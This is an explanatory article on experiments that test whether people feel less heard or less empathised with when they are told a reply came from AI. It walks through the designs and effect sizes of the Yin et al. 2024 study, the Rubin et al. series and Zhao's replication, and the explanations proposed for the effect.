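# How knowing a reply came from AI changes whether people feel understood

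## What the experiments measure and how they separate wording from source

Many people now tell chatbots about grief, quarrels and fear, and psychologists have begun to test how people judge the replies when they know, or think they know, who wrote them. Readers often rate AI-written replies above human-written ones when the stated author is the same, which researchers call the AI advantage. They also tend to rate a reply lower if they believe an AI system wrote it, even when the wording is the same, which is called the AI penalty. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleagues coined both terms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

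In one common version of the experiment, volunteers in an online study write a few lines to a partner about something painful, such as a father going into hospital and a brother who never called. Sixty seconds later, they receive a kind reply that names their worry and anger and wishes them well. Half the volunteers have been told beforehand that the partner is another participant, and half that it is an AI. Everyone then rates how empathic the reply was. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure, and an AI wrote every reply in both groups.

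The model writes a new reply to each story, so no two volunteers read exactly the same words. But both groups get the same kind of wording on average, so a difference in their ratings that is too large for chance must come from the label, which is what the researchers told them about the reply's source. The true source is the person or AI that actually wrote the reply.

### Feeling heard

Feeling heard is the sense that whoever replied has understood, validated and valued the person who spoke. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) measured it as the outcome of their experiment in *AI can help people feel heard*. The idea was already part of a model of how two people become close, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988. In their model, one person discloses something personal and the other responds. Disclosing feelings does more to build closeness than disclosing facts.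 The two become closer if the first person concludes from the response that the other understands her situation, accepts her and cares about her. Psychologists call that conclusion perceived partner responsiveness.

*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model with diaries that people filled in right after their everyday interactions. In the second study, participants answered three questions about responsiveness: how much their partner had understood them, whether their partner had found them acceptable, and "How much did you feel cared for?"

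Reis and Shaver held that the speaker's interpretation of a reply matters more for closeness than what the listener actually said. If they were right, a label saying who wrote a reply can change how heard someone feels by changing how they interpret the same words. A reader who thinks a stranger wrote "I'm so sorry you went through that" can take it as a sign of the stranger's state of mind, while a reader who thinks a program wrote it may doubt that there is any state of mind behind it. This is a reason to expect some AI penalty, but their model doesn't predict how large it should be compared with the effect of good or bad wording.

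Some questionnaires in this area cover a lasting relationship, while others cover a single conversation. *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* describes a standard scale of perceived responsiveness that has twelve statements about a lasting partner, such as "My partner truly listens to me". In *Feeling heard*, Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023) set out to measure the experience of a single conversation. They started from five components: freedom to say what one wants; the other person's attention, empathy and respect; and common ground, the sense that "we" understand each other. They had expected to score each component separately, but in their survey data the five rose and fell together so closely that they settled on one eight-item scale, built around the statement "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". Not all of this scale suits an experiment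 with one message and one reply. A participant can judge from a single reply whether the writer paid attention, but Roos and colleagues describe common ground as something two people build by going back and forth.

### The three parts of empathy

Many researchers ask participants about empathy as well as, or instead of, feeling heard, and the word can refer to several things. Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, warns of the "jingle fallacy", assuming that two phenomena are the same because they share a name. Research on AI replies usually splits empathy into three parts. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked readers of relationship advice to rate their agreement with one statement about each part on a five-point scale.

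| Part | Usual technical name | What it means | Statement that readers rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Cognitive empathy | Grasping what the other person feels | "The author seems to detect the emotional state of the advisee" |
| Sharing | Affective or emotional empathy | Feeling it too | "The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee" |
| Care | Motivational empathy | Wanting to help | "The author seems to be motivated to engage empathetically with the advisee" |

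The statement used to measure sharing combines two things, since a reader might agree with it only because the writer mentions a breakup of their own. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a single statement measures less precisely than several together. All three statements also refer to "the author", so readers can base their ratings on beliefs about people and machines as well as on the text.

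Other researchers separate how people judge a reply from how they say it makes them feel. Someone could call a reply compassionate and remain unmoved by it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht used statements about the reply, such as "The response was compassionate", and about the reader's reaction, such as "Reading this response makes me feel cared for". From their second study on, they scored the two kinds separately, as empathy and as feeling heard.

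There is reason to expect an AI label to lower some parts of perceived empathy more than others. A program can correctly recognize that a person is sad, but it is less clear whether it can share her sadness or want her to feel better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as lacking the capacity to truly feel or care. Most of the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) also distinguished human from AI empathy by what the study calls resonating and caring. Effort may matter too, since a friend who listens gives up time and energy and a chatbot gives up nothing. If the label lowers perceived sharing and care but not perceived understanding, a single overall empathy score will obscure the difference.

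### Two designs, and how to read their numbers

In the hospital example, AI writes every reply, so researchers can isolate the label's effect on AI-written replies but cannot tell how human-written replies would have been rated. To find out, they vary both the true source and the label. People and an AI system both write replies, and each kind is labeled as human half the time and as AI the other half. This two-by-two design produces four groups of ratings. The averages below are invented and use a scale of feeling heard from 1 to 7.

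| | Label: human | Label: AI | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Column average | 5.4 | 4.8 | |

The source effect is the difference between the row averages (5.5 − 4.7 = 0.8), an AI advantage. The label effect is the difference between the column averages (5.4 − 4.8 = 0.6), the AI penalty. An interaction would mean that the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other. Here the AI label lowers the score by 0.6 points in both rows, so there is no interaction.

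If the bottom-right number were 4.9 instead of 4.4, the AI label would still lower ratings of AI-written replies by 0.6 points, but it would lower ratings of human-written ones by only 0.1. The interaction would be the difference between these effects, 0.5, and the average label effect would fall to 0.35. A researcher who had used only AI-written replies would still report 0.6. The two designs can therefore give different AI penalties for the same population even when both are carried out correctly.

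Outside the laboratory, labels are mostly true or missing. When labels are true, AI-written replies score 5.2 and human-written replies score 5.0 (the diagonal of the table). The 0.2 difference is the source effect minus the label effect, 0.8 − 0.6. This subtraction works for any four numbers in the table, with or without an interaction. An experiment with only true labels therefore measures the net difference but not the size of the two opposing effects.

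Some experiments compare true labels with no labels at all. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) told some readers who wrote each reply and left others blind to it. Suppose the blind readers rated AI 0.8 points higher than humans and the informed readers rated it 0.2 points higher. Statistically, this would be an interaction between source and labelling. In the terms of the table, however, the 0.6-point reduction is the ordinary label effect, provided the labels work equally on both kinds of text. "Interaction" therefore means different things in the two layouts, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

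If people rate replies labeled "human" higher than those labeled "AI", the "AI" label may lower ratings or the "human" label may raise them. Festor and colleagues included a group with no label in their first experiment, which helps distinguish these effects, although readers without a label can still guess the source.

Because raw points depend on the scale, researchers usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread within a group. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a 0.6-point penalty for the AI label gives d = 0.3. For two bell-shaped groups with equal spread, a d of 0.3 means that the curves share about 88 percent of their area, and that about 62 percent of the people who saw the human label would rate the reply above the average of those who saw the AI label. A randomly chosen person from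 the human-label group would give a higher rating than one from the AI-label group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. An effect of this size is hard to see in any one person, and finding it reliably takes a large sample. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, calculated that an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.3 requires about 175 people per group. For comparison, Ovsyannikova and colleagues took 0.4 as the average effect in social psychology when they planned their samples. When each person rates both kinds of reply, some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, and the resulting d is not directly comparable.

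### Recipients and third-party readers

The woman whose father is in hospital is a recipient, because the reply answers her own experience. Festor's participants were third-party readers, who judged advice written for someone else, an imaginary friend facing a breakup. Third-party studies are cheaper and easier to control, since hundreds of people can rate the same fixed texts. But in Reis and Shaver's model, only the person who disclosed something can feel understood, so a third-party reader can at most predict that feeling or grade the text.

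Recipients and outside readers judge a reply on different grounds. A recipient knows what she left out of her message and whether the reply guessed it correctly. She may also want something from the writer, such as concern for her in particular, that matters little to a reader with no stake in the story. This suggests that recipients would mind an AI label more than readers do, though they might mind it less if people in distress accept comfort from any source. Ovsyannikova's readers also saw an AI-written and a human-written reply to each story as a pair, whereas a recipient often sees one reply and has nothing to compare it with. Ovsyannikova and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to recipients.

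In three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in up to twenty invented situations each and read replies prepared in advance. In a fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and returned hours later to read replies written for them. This design was more realistic but allowed fewer trials per person.

### Deception and manipulation checks

Half the cells in a two-by-two design carry a false label, and in the one-source design everyone in the human-label group is given one. Researchers cannot avoid false labels if they want to change the stated author while keeping the wording the same, and they normally tell participants the truth afterwards, as Festor and colleagues did. Wenger and colleagues used only true labels, because people outside the laboratory usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Their participants also chose the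 source themselves, so the study measures how people rate help they have chosen and does not isolate the effect of the label.

A false label has no effect on participants who overlook it. A manipulation check tests whether they noticed it, usually by asking them to recall who they were told wrote the replies. In Festor's first experiment, 288 of 931 people (31 percent) failed this check. For the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page, next to an icon of a person or a robot, and 103 of 616 (17 percent) failed. These failures dilute the measured effect. If the true penalty is 0.6 points and 30 percent of participants never notice the label, the average penalty across all participants is only 0.42 points.

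Dropping participants who fail restores the contrast, but the remaining groups may no longer be alike, as random assignment was meant to make them. Festor's first experiment ended with 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group without a label. Random assignment should have put roughly 310 in each, so the experiment lost about half of the no-label group but only about one in seven of the AI-label group.

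Participants may also remember a label without believing it. Someone told that a stranger wrote a fluent, considerate paragraph in sixty seconds may suspect a chatbot. Rubin and colleagues therefore measured how much participants thought AI had helped with the "human" replies, and those who suspected more help found the replies less empathic. These doubts narrow the gap between the groups, so the measured penalty is probably smaller than it would be if everyone believed the labels. But the researchers did not assign the suspicion, and some participants may have suspected AI because a reply already seemed hollow.

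## The 2024 experiment that crossed a reply's true author with its stated author

Yin, Jia and Wakslak published their experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2024, and later researchers in this area routinely start from it. They used the two-by-two design with recipients as participants, which let them compare the sizes of the AI advantage and the AI penalty in one experiment. They made their data public, and cjleelab's Korean course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* (roughly, "practice in experiments and statistical analysis") reruns the analysis step by step, with far more detail than the paper's abstract.

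### How the experiment ran

In the first of the experiment's three stages, 540 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, described aloud a complex situation they were dealing with, and software transcribed the recordings. They also rated how strongly they felt six emotions about it (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust) from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded 39 people who had said too little. The situations varied in seriousness. One participant was thinking of sending a son to live with his father, another was caring for a partner who had been hit by a car, and a third could not decide whether to repair or replace a truck.

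In the second stage, other online participants read the transcripts and wrote replies meant to make the speaker feel understood. Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot, got the same transcripts and was told to respond empathetically. The researchers held Bing's replies to the median length of the human ones. This was useful because chatbots tend to write more than people do. In an earlier comparison with doctors answering questions on Reddit, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out, the chatbot's answers were significantly longer, so readers may have favored them partly for their length.

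In the third stage, 456 of the original speakers came back, and each read one reply. They were told only at this stage whether another person or Bing Chat had written it, and for about half of them this was false. Since they had already spoken, the label could not change what they disclosed. The delay also made a human author more believable than if the reply had arrived after sixty seconds. Few people dropped out between the second and third stages, and the losses were similar for human replies (12 of 233) and AI replies (16 of 250), so the groups should have remained comparable.

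### Two effects that nearly cancelled out

Recipients rated how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for, and their score for feeling heard was the average of the six ratings. cjleelab gives the average scores for each true author and each stated author, along with the differences between the groups. These are enough to calculate the average for each of the four combinations to about a tenth of a point on the 7-point scale.

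| Feeling heard (1 to 7) | Label: human | Label: AI | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| A person wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Column average | 5.8 | 5.1 | |

With the label held constant, recipients felt 0.57 points more heard by Bing's replies than by human ones. The AI label lowered feeling heard by 0.68 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.94). This effect size, d = 0.49, means that a random person from the human-label group would have about a 64 percent chance of giving a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group.

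The AI label lowered ratings of Bing's replies by about 0.7 points and ratings of the human replies by about the same amount, with no sign of an interaction (p = 0.94). This counts against the explanation that readers half notice something hollow in AI text and the label confirms their suspicion, because the label should then have lowered ratings of Bing's replies more.

When the labels were true, Bing's replies scored 5.4 and human replies scored 5.5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.56). Wakslak said in a press release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out".

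Honestly labeled human and AI replies scored about equally, but the experiment could not establish equality very precisely. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about half a point in favor of the human replies to about a quarter of a point in favor of Bing's. With roughly 115 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was around d = 0.37 or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest preference for either kind of reply.

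### Accuracy, understanding and connection

Recipients also rated the accuracy of the reply, using statements such as "The response accurately summarizes what I said", and whether the responder had understood them. A connection score combined their ratings of closeness, connectedness and trust toward the responder. The AI advantage was similar on all of these measures, but the AI penalty varied. In the table, a positive d in the last column means Bing's replies scored higher than human ones when both were labeled truthfully.

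| Outcome | AI advantage (points) | AI penalty (points) | Bing compared with human, true labels (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Responder understood me | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.17 |

The penalty was smallest for accuracy and almost three times as large for connection, and the confidence intervals for those two penalties do not overlap. Accuracy depends mostly on the words, which a recipient can check against what she said, while connection depends on her relation to whoever wrote them. Honestly labeled Bing replies even scored slightly higher on accuracy, though only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

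The AI label also lowered ratings of understanding by 0.70 points (middle rows), a less expected result than its effect on perceived sharing and care. Recipients seem to have judged whether the reply summarized their situation correctly separately from whether the responder understood it, and the label affected the second judgment much more.

Yin and colleagues expected replies labeled as AI to be rated lower partly because people think AI lacks a mind, so they asked participants how much Bing could think, plan and remember, and how much it could feel things like pain and joy. The size of the label's effect on connection varied with both kinds of answer (p = 0.002 and p = 0.005). The evidence was weaker for feeling heard (p = 0.08 for each). Beliefs about AI minds may therefore explain some of the lost connection, but it is unclear how much of the drop in feeling heard they explain.

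Attitudes toward Bing made a larger difference. Participants rated their attitude on a scale from negative to positive, with zero as neutral. In cjleelab's model, the AI penalty for feeling heard was 0.90 points among people with a neutral attitude, and it shrank by 0.41 for each point of liking. Someone at +2 would show almost no penalty, and someone at −1 would show a penalty of 1.3 points. Wakslak wondered in the USC release whether the penalty might fade as people become more positive about AI. The result is consistent with that idea but is weak evidence for it. The attitude questions come after the ratings of the reply in the data file, which suggests that participants answered them last. If so, some people may have liked Bing because they had just read a kind message with its name on it, which would make their attitude a result of feeling heard as well as a cause.

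### Emotions afterwards

Recipients also reported their mood after reading. USC announced that AI responses were associated with more hope and less distress, and that people felt an "uncanny valley" unease when told that the reply came from AI. The data somewhat support both claims, but the effects on mood are much weaker than those on feeling heard.

The true source affected hope (p = 0.03) and distress (p = 0.02). The label had no clear effect on either, but it did affect how creeped out and how ambivalent people felt (p = 0.03 for both). It did not affect how uncomfortable they felt, and neither the source nor the label detectably changed loneliness, happiness or fear. Each of the four positive results explains about 1 percent of the variation between people, compared with 6 percent for the label's effect on feeling heard. With two effects tested on each of eleven mood measures, chance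 alone would produce about one result below the usual threshold of 0.05, and none of the four would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

A short message was unlikely to do much more, since the participants were still dealing with the layoff or the injured partner. The main finding is that labeling a reply as AI clearly changed how people judged the reply and its author. The experiment can't establish whether the label also changed how they felt about their own lives.

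### Why Bing's replies did better

Yin and colleagues offered two explanations for the AI advantage. One was that Bing was better at working out what people felt. They asked Bing and the human responders to estimate how strongly each speaker felt six emotions, then compared the estimates with the speaker's own ratings. For the 221 speakers with both sets of estimates, Bing was off by 1.3 points on average and the humans by 1.5.

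Bing guessed people's sadness, fear, disgust and happiness more accurately than the human responders did. The gap was widest for sadness, at a third of a point. Bing's lead on surprise was within the range of chance, and on anger both missed by 1.6 points. Bing's overall lead of a fifth of a point was real but small, and it seems unlikely to explain most of the half-point difference in how heard people felt.

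The other explanation concerns the content of the replies. In a follow-up study, third-party readers scored 482 of the replies on a 7-point scale for emotional support, such as acknowledging a feeling, and for practical advice. Bing's replies averaged 5.8 for emotional support and the human replies 4.6 (d = 1.0). For practical advice, Bing's replies averaged 3.3 and the human replies 4.3. The readers also predicted that Bing's replies would make people feel more heard than the human replies would, by half a point, which is close to the difference recipients had reported.

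Yin, Jia and Wakslak concluded that Bing showed "superior discipline" by offering emotional support while avoiding excessive practical suggestions. The data support the claim about emotional support better than the claim about suggestions. Recipients whose replies scored higher for emotional support did feel more heard, though this explained only about 3 percent of the variation. The amount of practical advice had no relation to feeling heard (a correlation of −0.02). Advice may still have had an indirect effect by leaving less room for anything else in a short reply. The link with emotional support also does not prove that the support caused Bing's advantage, because Bing's replies may have been better in other ways that went along with it.

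Bing's consistency probably also helped its average scores. Ratings for feeling heard varied more for the human replies (standard deviation 1.56) than for Bing's (1.22), and readers' scores for emotional support varied nearly twice as much for the human replies. The people differed in how well they wrote, while Bing produced much the same competent paragraph each time. AI can have a higher average because it rarely writes a poor reply, even if the best human replies are as good as anything it writes.

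### How far the result reaches

The human responders were strangers recruited online, and the USC release describes them as untrained. The experiment therefore shows an AI advantage only over people who lacked both a counselor's training and the years of shared history that a friend who knew the son or the partner could have drawn on. Ovsyannikova and colleagues later addressed training by comparing AI with crisis-line volunteers, though third-party readers judged the replies. The limit applies less to the AI penalty, which compares the same kind of text under two labels. But the "human" label here meant an unknown participant, and people might mind an AI label more if the alternative were someone close to them.

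The design also lacked a group with no label, so part of the measured AI penalty may be a bonus for the human label.

Each recipient saw one reply and could not write back, which may have favored Bing. Of ten Bing replies that cjleelab prints, eight contain the words "that sounds like a very", and seven tell the recipient that they deserve something, such as happiness, support or peace. Nobody could notice this repetition from a single reply, but someone who used the same chatbot every evening for a month probably would, and the AI advantage might then shrink. A longer exchange could also help the AI, which could ask questions and correct its mistakes, so the experiment may have overstated or understated the advantage.

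Bing Chat was an early product, so the size of its advantage over human writers in 2023 is weak evidence of how large AI's advantage is today. The penalty for labeling a reply as AI-written depends less on the quality of one model. It appeared again in later experiments with newer models, including a series by Rubin and colleagues in which AI wrote every reply. Wenger and colleagues cite that series as a replication.

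## Nine studies in which AI wrote every reply

Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with a total of 6,282 participants, mainly comparing how people responded to AI-written replies when they were labeled as human or as AI. This design is easier to repeat than one that needs hundreds of human replies, so the researchers could vary the replies, the wait and the model to see whether the AI penalty persisted.

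### The basic experiment

As in the hospital example, the 725 participants in Study 1a described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while their supposed partner wrote, and rated the reply. GPT-4 wrote the replies. According to Zhao, the researchers had prompted it to address each participant's experience and to include understanding, sharing and care.

Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it higher for general empathy (d = 0.34). The gap was a little wider for "positivity resonance" (d = 0.43), the average of three ratings: mutual warmth and concern, mutual energy and uplift, and mutual trust and respect. All three describe something two parties share, so a reader who thinks a program wrote the reply has an obvious reason to give lower ratings on them, whatever the wording.

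Across the series, the label also changed the feelings people reported. People who saw the human label felt more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less disturbed, angry, distressed and annoyed, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, which carries the journal publisher's press release. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had found only faint effects of the label on mood, but the two results are compatible. Feeling validated or annoyed by a reply is a reaction to the reply itself, while most of Yin's mood questions were about more general states such as loneliness and fear.

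Unlike Yin's speakers, Rubin's participants were told whether their partner was a human or an AI before they began to write, which makes the result of Study 1a slightly harder to interpret. Those who thought they were writing to an AI might have disclosed less or written more coldly, giving GPT-4 less to respond to. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, provide some evidence against this. In two of their studies, people described a bad encounter to a partner they believed to be human or AI, and word counts showed no significant difference in how much negative emotion, anxiety, anger or sadness they expressed. In one of the two, people wrote somewhat fewer negative words to the AI (p = 0.06), so a small difference remains possible.

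The penalty persisted when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived, the number of exchanges and the language model. These variations address different doubts about the result. For instance, a long reply after one minute may look implausible from a stranger, and a single exchange leaves no chance to correct a misunderstanding. According to the press release, however, all the interactions were brief, and a few extra exchanges involve far less contact than months of regular use.

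### Zhao's replication

Dora Zhao, a PhD student, repeated Study 1a in December 2025 as a class project. Zhao used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer and cheaper model from Google, and recruited 348 people online. Zhao excluded 66 who failed an attention check, 2 who described nothing emotional, and 8 who received a reply that missed the point. For example, one person gave "Asking about natal charts" as an emotional experience and got an explanation of natal charts. The remaining 272 people had a median age of 46.5, compared with an average of 28 in the original study.

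An independent researcher using a different model and an older sample also found the penalty, at the first attempt. General empathy averaged 8.46 out of 10 under the AI label and 9.15 under the human label (d = 0.47, p < 0.001). Positivity resonance averaged 69.7 out of 100 under the AI label and 77.6 under the human label (d = 0.37). The estimate for empathy is larger than the original 0.34, but with a sample this size the plausible range runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the result is not evidence that the penalty has grown.

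Zhao's prose gives different averages, 8.03 and 8.94, probably because the printed averages exclude outliers. Zhao followed the original team in dropping ratings more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. When most people answer 8 or more out of 10, only very low ratings can be that far from the mean. The printed averages are consistent with dropping nine people from the AI-label group and four from the human-label group, and putting them back gives almost exactly the averages in the prose. If this explanation is right, the rule removed the most dissatisfied readers, most of whom had seen the AI label, and reduced the penalty from 0.9 points to 0.7.

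In both the original series and the replication, the AI label lowered ratings somewhat, but even the lower averages were high. The press release on Rubin's studies overstates this when it opens by saying that people "tend to reject" emotional support from a chatbot unless it carries a false human label, since people who give a reply 8 out of 10 for empathy have not rejected it.

### Which replies lose most

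Rubin and colleagues tested whether the AI label harms some parts of empathy more than others by prompting the AI to write replies that emphasized understanding, sharing or care. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated the replies that emphasized understanding almost the same under either label. Replies that emphasized sharing or care seemed more empathic when participants thought a person had written them.

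The wording differed here, which makes the test stronger than a questionnaire alone. "It makes sense that you felt betrayed when he didn't call" is equally true whether a person or a program writes it, but "My heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer's own feelings and is false if the writer has none.

The results are less consistent when people rate the three parts of empathy separately. Zhao reports that the original team found the pattern in Study 1b but not in Study 1a. In Zhao's own data, the label significantly lowered ratings of sharing and care, while the drop for understanding fell just short of significance (p = 0.078). Such a near miss is weak evidence of no effect, and Zhao reports no test of whether the three drops differ.

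In Yin's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of understanding about as much as ratings of feeling heard. But Yin's recipients judged whether somebody had understood them, while Rubin's participants judged the overall empathy of a reply that focused on understanding. The label therefore seems to only slightly lower ratings of a reply that shows understanding, but it can considerably weaken people's belief that anyone was there to understand them.

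### Suspected AI help

The more Rubin's participants suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply, the less empathic they found it. According to the press release, their ratings of support, positivity resonance and positive emotions were lower too. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the work with five studies, also examined AI replies that people thought a human had edited. It concluded that belief in any AI involvement reduced the ratings.

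Zhao expected the same result but reported that the test was not significant (p = 0.28). However, Zhao tested whether suspicion of AI help in the human-label group mattered more than belief in human help in the AI-label group, while Rubin's finding concerned the human-label group alone. Zhao's printed coefficients imply that ratings in that group fell by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation of suspicion, which would be statistically significant if tested alone (p ≈ 0.03). Belief that a person had helped the AI made no detectable difference. The replication therefore gives some support to Rubin's finding, although an exploratory result of this size could easily be due to chance.

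A hollow reply may itself make readers suspect AI, a problem that explicit labels avoid. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that readers who suspected AI had helped write someone's profile greeting judged that person as less warm, a finding that became known as the "Replicant Effect". *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports that the loss of warmth persists when readers know from a label that the sender used AI. Belief in AI help can therefore lower ratings, though these readers were judging the sender's character and had not asked for comfort.

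How often this matters outside the laboratory depends on how often people wonder whether AI wrote a message. Most don't wonder this about personal messages, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Most People Do Not Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was* (2026). A questionnaire that asks about AI help raises a possibility that the reader of a condolence note might never have considered. But that could change, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* warns that perceived sincerity may fade once people assume that AI writes every message. Human writers would then face the AI penalty too, even if they had written every word themselves.

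### Waiting for a person

The last studies in the series measured how much people valued the human label by letting them choose between an immediate AI reply and a reply from a person after a wait of varying length. Many chose to wait. According to the Harvard summary, they expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Wenger and colleagues also found that people preferred human replies when they could choose.

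In one of these studies, the person would only read about the participant's experience and not reply. Some participants still chose to wait, and *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response* reports that some would wait up to two years, whether for a reply or just for a reader. Two years is hard to take literally, since the quarrel or bad news would be long over, and is probably a way of saying that an AI reply is no substitute at all. But the choice of a silent reader is informative, because there is no text to judge, so these people could not have been waiting for better wording.

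### Three explanations

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why people value the same words less when they come from a machine. One is that empathy shows effort. Anat Perry, the psychologist at the Hebrew University who led Rubin's series, argued in 2023 that people value human empathy because it is demanding and limited. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes her view that AI "entails no emotional or time cost" and so cannot show that the recipient in particular matters. The idea resembles a principle from biology, that a signal is believable when it demands a lot from the sender or is hard to fake. By the same reasoning, the work of finding words for a feeling is evidence of the feeling.

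Perry has since put more weight on what empathy predicts about a relationship. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and whether the other person will stand by them later. For example, a friend who stays up late to listen is also likely to come to the hospital. If empathy becomes easy or automated, it no longer predicts these things.

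A further explanation is that people think AI cannot feel. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather made a philosophical version of this argument in 2022, writing about AI in healthcare. As Schaich Borg and Read (2024) summarize it in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, parts of empathy can be unconscious, but conveying genuine care requires conscious attention to the other person. This argument is about what care is, so it explains the ratings only if ordinary people believe something similar, which they seem to. In a pilot study by Raveendhran and Foulk, 199 Americans rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.4 out of 7 and AI's at 2.7. Research on "mind perception" (what kinds of mind people attribute to others) finds more broadly that people often credit AI with the ability to plan and reason, but much less often with the ability to feel.

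The explanations overlap, since someone who cares usually makes an effort and comes back. But they predict different results for certain changes to the experiment.

| Change to the experiment | If effort matters | If future commitment matters | If the capacity to feel matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers learn that the human writer spent 20 seconds, not 20 minutes | Much smaller penalty | Somewhat smaller penalty | Little change |
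| Readers learn that they will meet the human writer again next week | Little change | Larger penalty | Little change |
| Readers come to believe that the AI has feelings | Little change | Little change | Smaller penalty |

Effort has the most direct evidence. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied the effort of the storyteller and the responder. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. Bingjie Liu, a communication researcher, studied reactions to a fictional friend who had AI help with a message. Participants thought this friend had made less effort, according to Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023). Help from another person did about as much damage as help from AI, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal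 Relationships* (2023). If that holds up, participants objected mainly to the friend handing over the job, whether to AI or to another person.

Effort probably explains only part of the effect, though. Elizabeth Kim's *Does it matter who wrote it?* (2026) describes a small experiment that varies effort and AI use separately. Everyone reads the same thank-you note from a coworker, and Kim tells them that AI wrote none, half or all of it and that it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. People rated how appreciated they felt on a scale from 0 to 10. The note scored 2.4 when they were told AI wrote all of it in 20 seconds, 5.8 when told it took 20 minutes, and 8.4 when told the coworker wrote it alone in 20 minutes. Stated effort made a large difference, but the all-AI note still scored 2.6 points lower than the coworker's when both were said to take 20 minutes. Kim has only 165 participants across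 six groups so far and is still collecting data, so the study is more useful for its design than for its current results.

In all of these message studies, a human sender had chosen to use AI, and readers could blame that person for it. Rubin's AI-labeled replies had no human sender to blame. Readers also judge effort partly from the text itself. Wenger's participants knew when AI had written a reply, but they still rated the AI replies they had chosen as taking more effort than the human ones, apparently because the AI replies were long and attentive.

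Future commitment does not easily explain Rubin's result, because the "other participant" was an anonymous stranger. The penalty appeared even though nobody could expect closeness or loyalty from such a person. Perry could answer that people respond to kindness out of habits they formed with family and friends, and that these habits persist with strangers. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with strangers. A fair test would need partners who expected to meet again.

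The belief that AI cannot feel best explains why replies that emphasized sharing and care lost more than those that emphasized understanding. It also fits the people who would wait for someone to read their words without replying, although reading takes time and so shows some effort too. The evidence from changing people's beliefs is encouraging but indirect, because it concerns motives rather than feelings. Tagesson and Stenseke cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), who told some participants that an AI had caring motives, some that it had manipulative ones, and others that it had none. Participants who were told it had caring motives found it more empathetic, especially when the system was more sophisticated. What people believe about an AI can therefore raise their ratings as well as lower them.

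Tagesson and Stenseke conclude that the penalty is a matter of attitude and that attitudes change. They also doubt Perry's argument that people value empathy because it demands something of the person giving it. In another experiment they cite, people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group, and they argue that the people hugged would hardly have thought the hug less genuine. This misses part of Perry's point, because a hug still takes a moment of someone's attention even if empathy is unlimited. Their stronger point is that today's chatbots, which respond warmly to everyone, are a poor test of whether people could ever feel singled out by an AI.

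### When the AI label helps

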